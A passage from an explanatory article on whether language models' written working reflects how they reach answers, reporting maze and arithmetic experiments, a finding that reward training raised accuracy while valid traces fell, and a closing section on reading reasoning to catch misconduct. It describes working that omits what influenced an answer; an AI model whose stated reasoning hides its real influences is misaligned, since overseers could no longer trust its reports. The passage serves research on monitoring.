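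Both groups also trained models on working from unrelated problems. This working cannot contain the computation for the problem being solved. The table gives final-answer accuracy in percent.

| Task | Trained on correct working | Trained on unrelated working | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes like those in training | 79.9 | 83.3 | 10.0 |
| Mathematics, up to 15 operations | 100.0 | 81.7 | 87.6 |
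| Mathematics, 15 operations | 98.8 | 19.9 | 24.7 |
| Mathematics, 20 operations | 83.3 | 16.5 | 18.0 |

In the mazes, unrelated working helped as much as correct working, which supports the view that extra tokens can be enough. In the mathematics problems, unrelated working did worse than no working, and on long problems only correct working helped much. The difference may be partly because a path is itself a series of moves, so a maze model can still record its progress as it writes the answer, whereas the mathematics model has to produce a single number. This can't be the whole explanation, because the maze model trained on answers alone could also do this and solved only 10%.

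A trace that fails the checker may still contain most of the computation. When Puduppully and colleagues scrambled roughly the first 30% of each training trace, the model wrote no valid traces, but it still solved 74.9% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as the model without working. Its later steps were readable, and the scrambled part still contained the names and values. Accuracy fell as they scrambled more.

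Taylor and colleagues trained models on breadth-first search and found that better steps do not always improve the answer. Rewarding right answers can also make the steps worse. After reinforcement learning on cave-like mazes, one of Valmeekam and colleagues' models rose from 56.2% to 89.1% correct paths, but the share of those paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For another model, trained on mazes without loops, about 98% of traces remained valid. Commercial reasoning models learn partly from similar rewards, but they are far larger and are first trained on ordinary text, so these percentages don't apply to them.

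### Why this matters for checking on models

People who read a model's reasoning to catch errors or misconduct need to know whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. The working can omit what influenced the answer if the model could have answered without writing it out, as happened with the hints. But when a task is too long for the network to do internally, some of the computation has to appear in the text, where a reader or program can check it. The research organisation METR takes a similar view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, treating working as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning and not as a full account of the model's reasoning. The queue from a long graph search is therefore better evidence of how a model reached its answer than a paragraph defending a yes-or-no answer.
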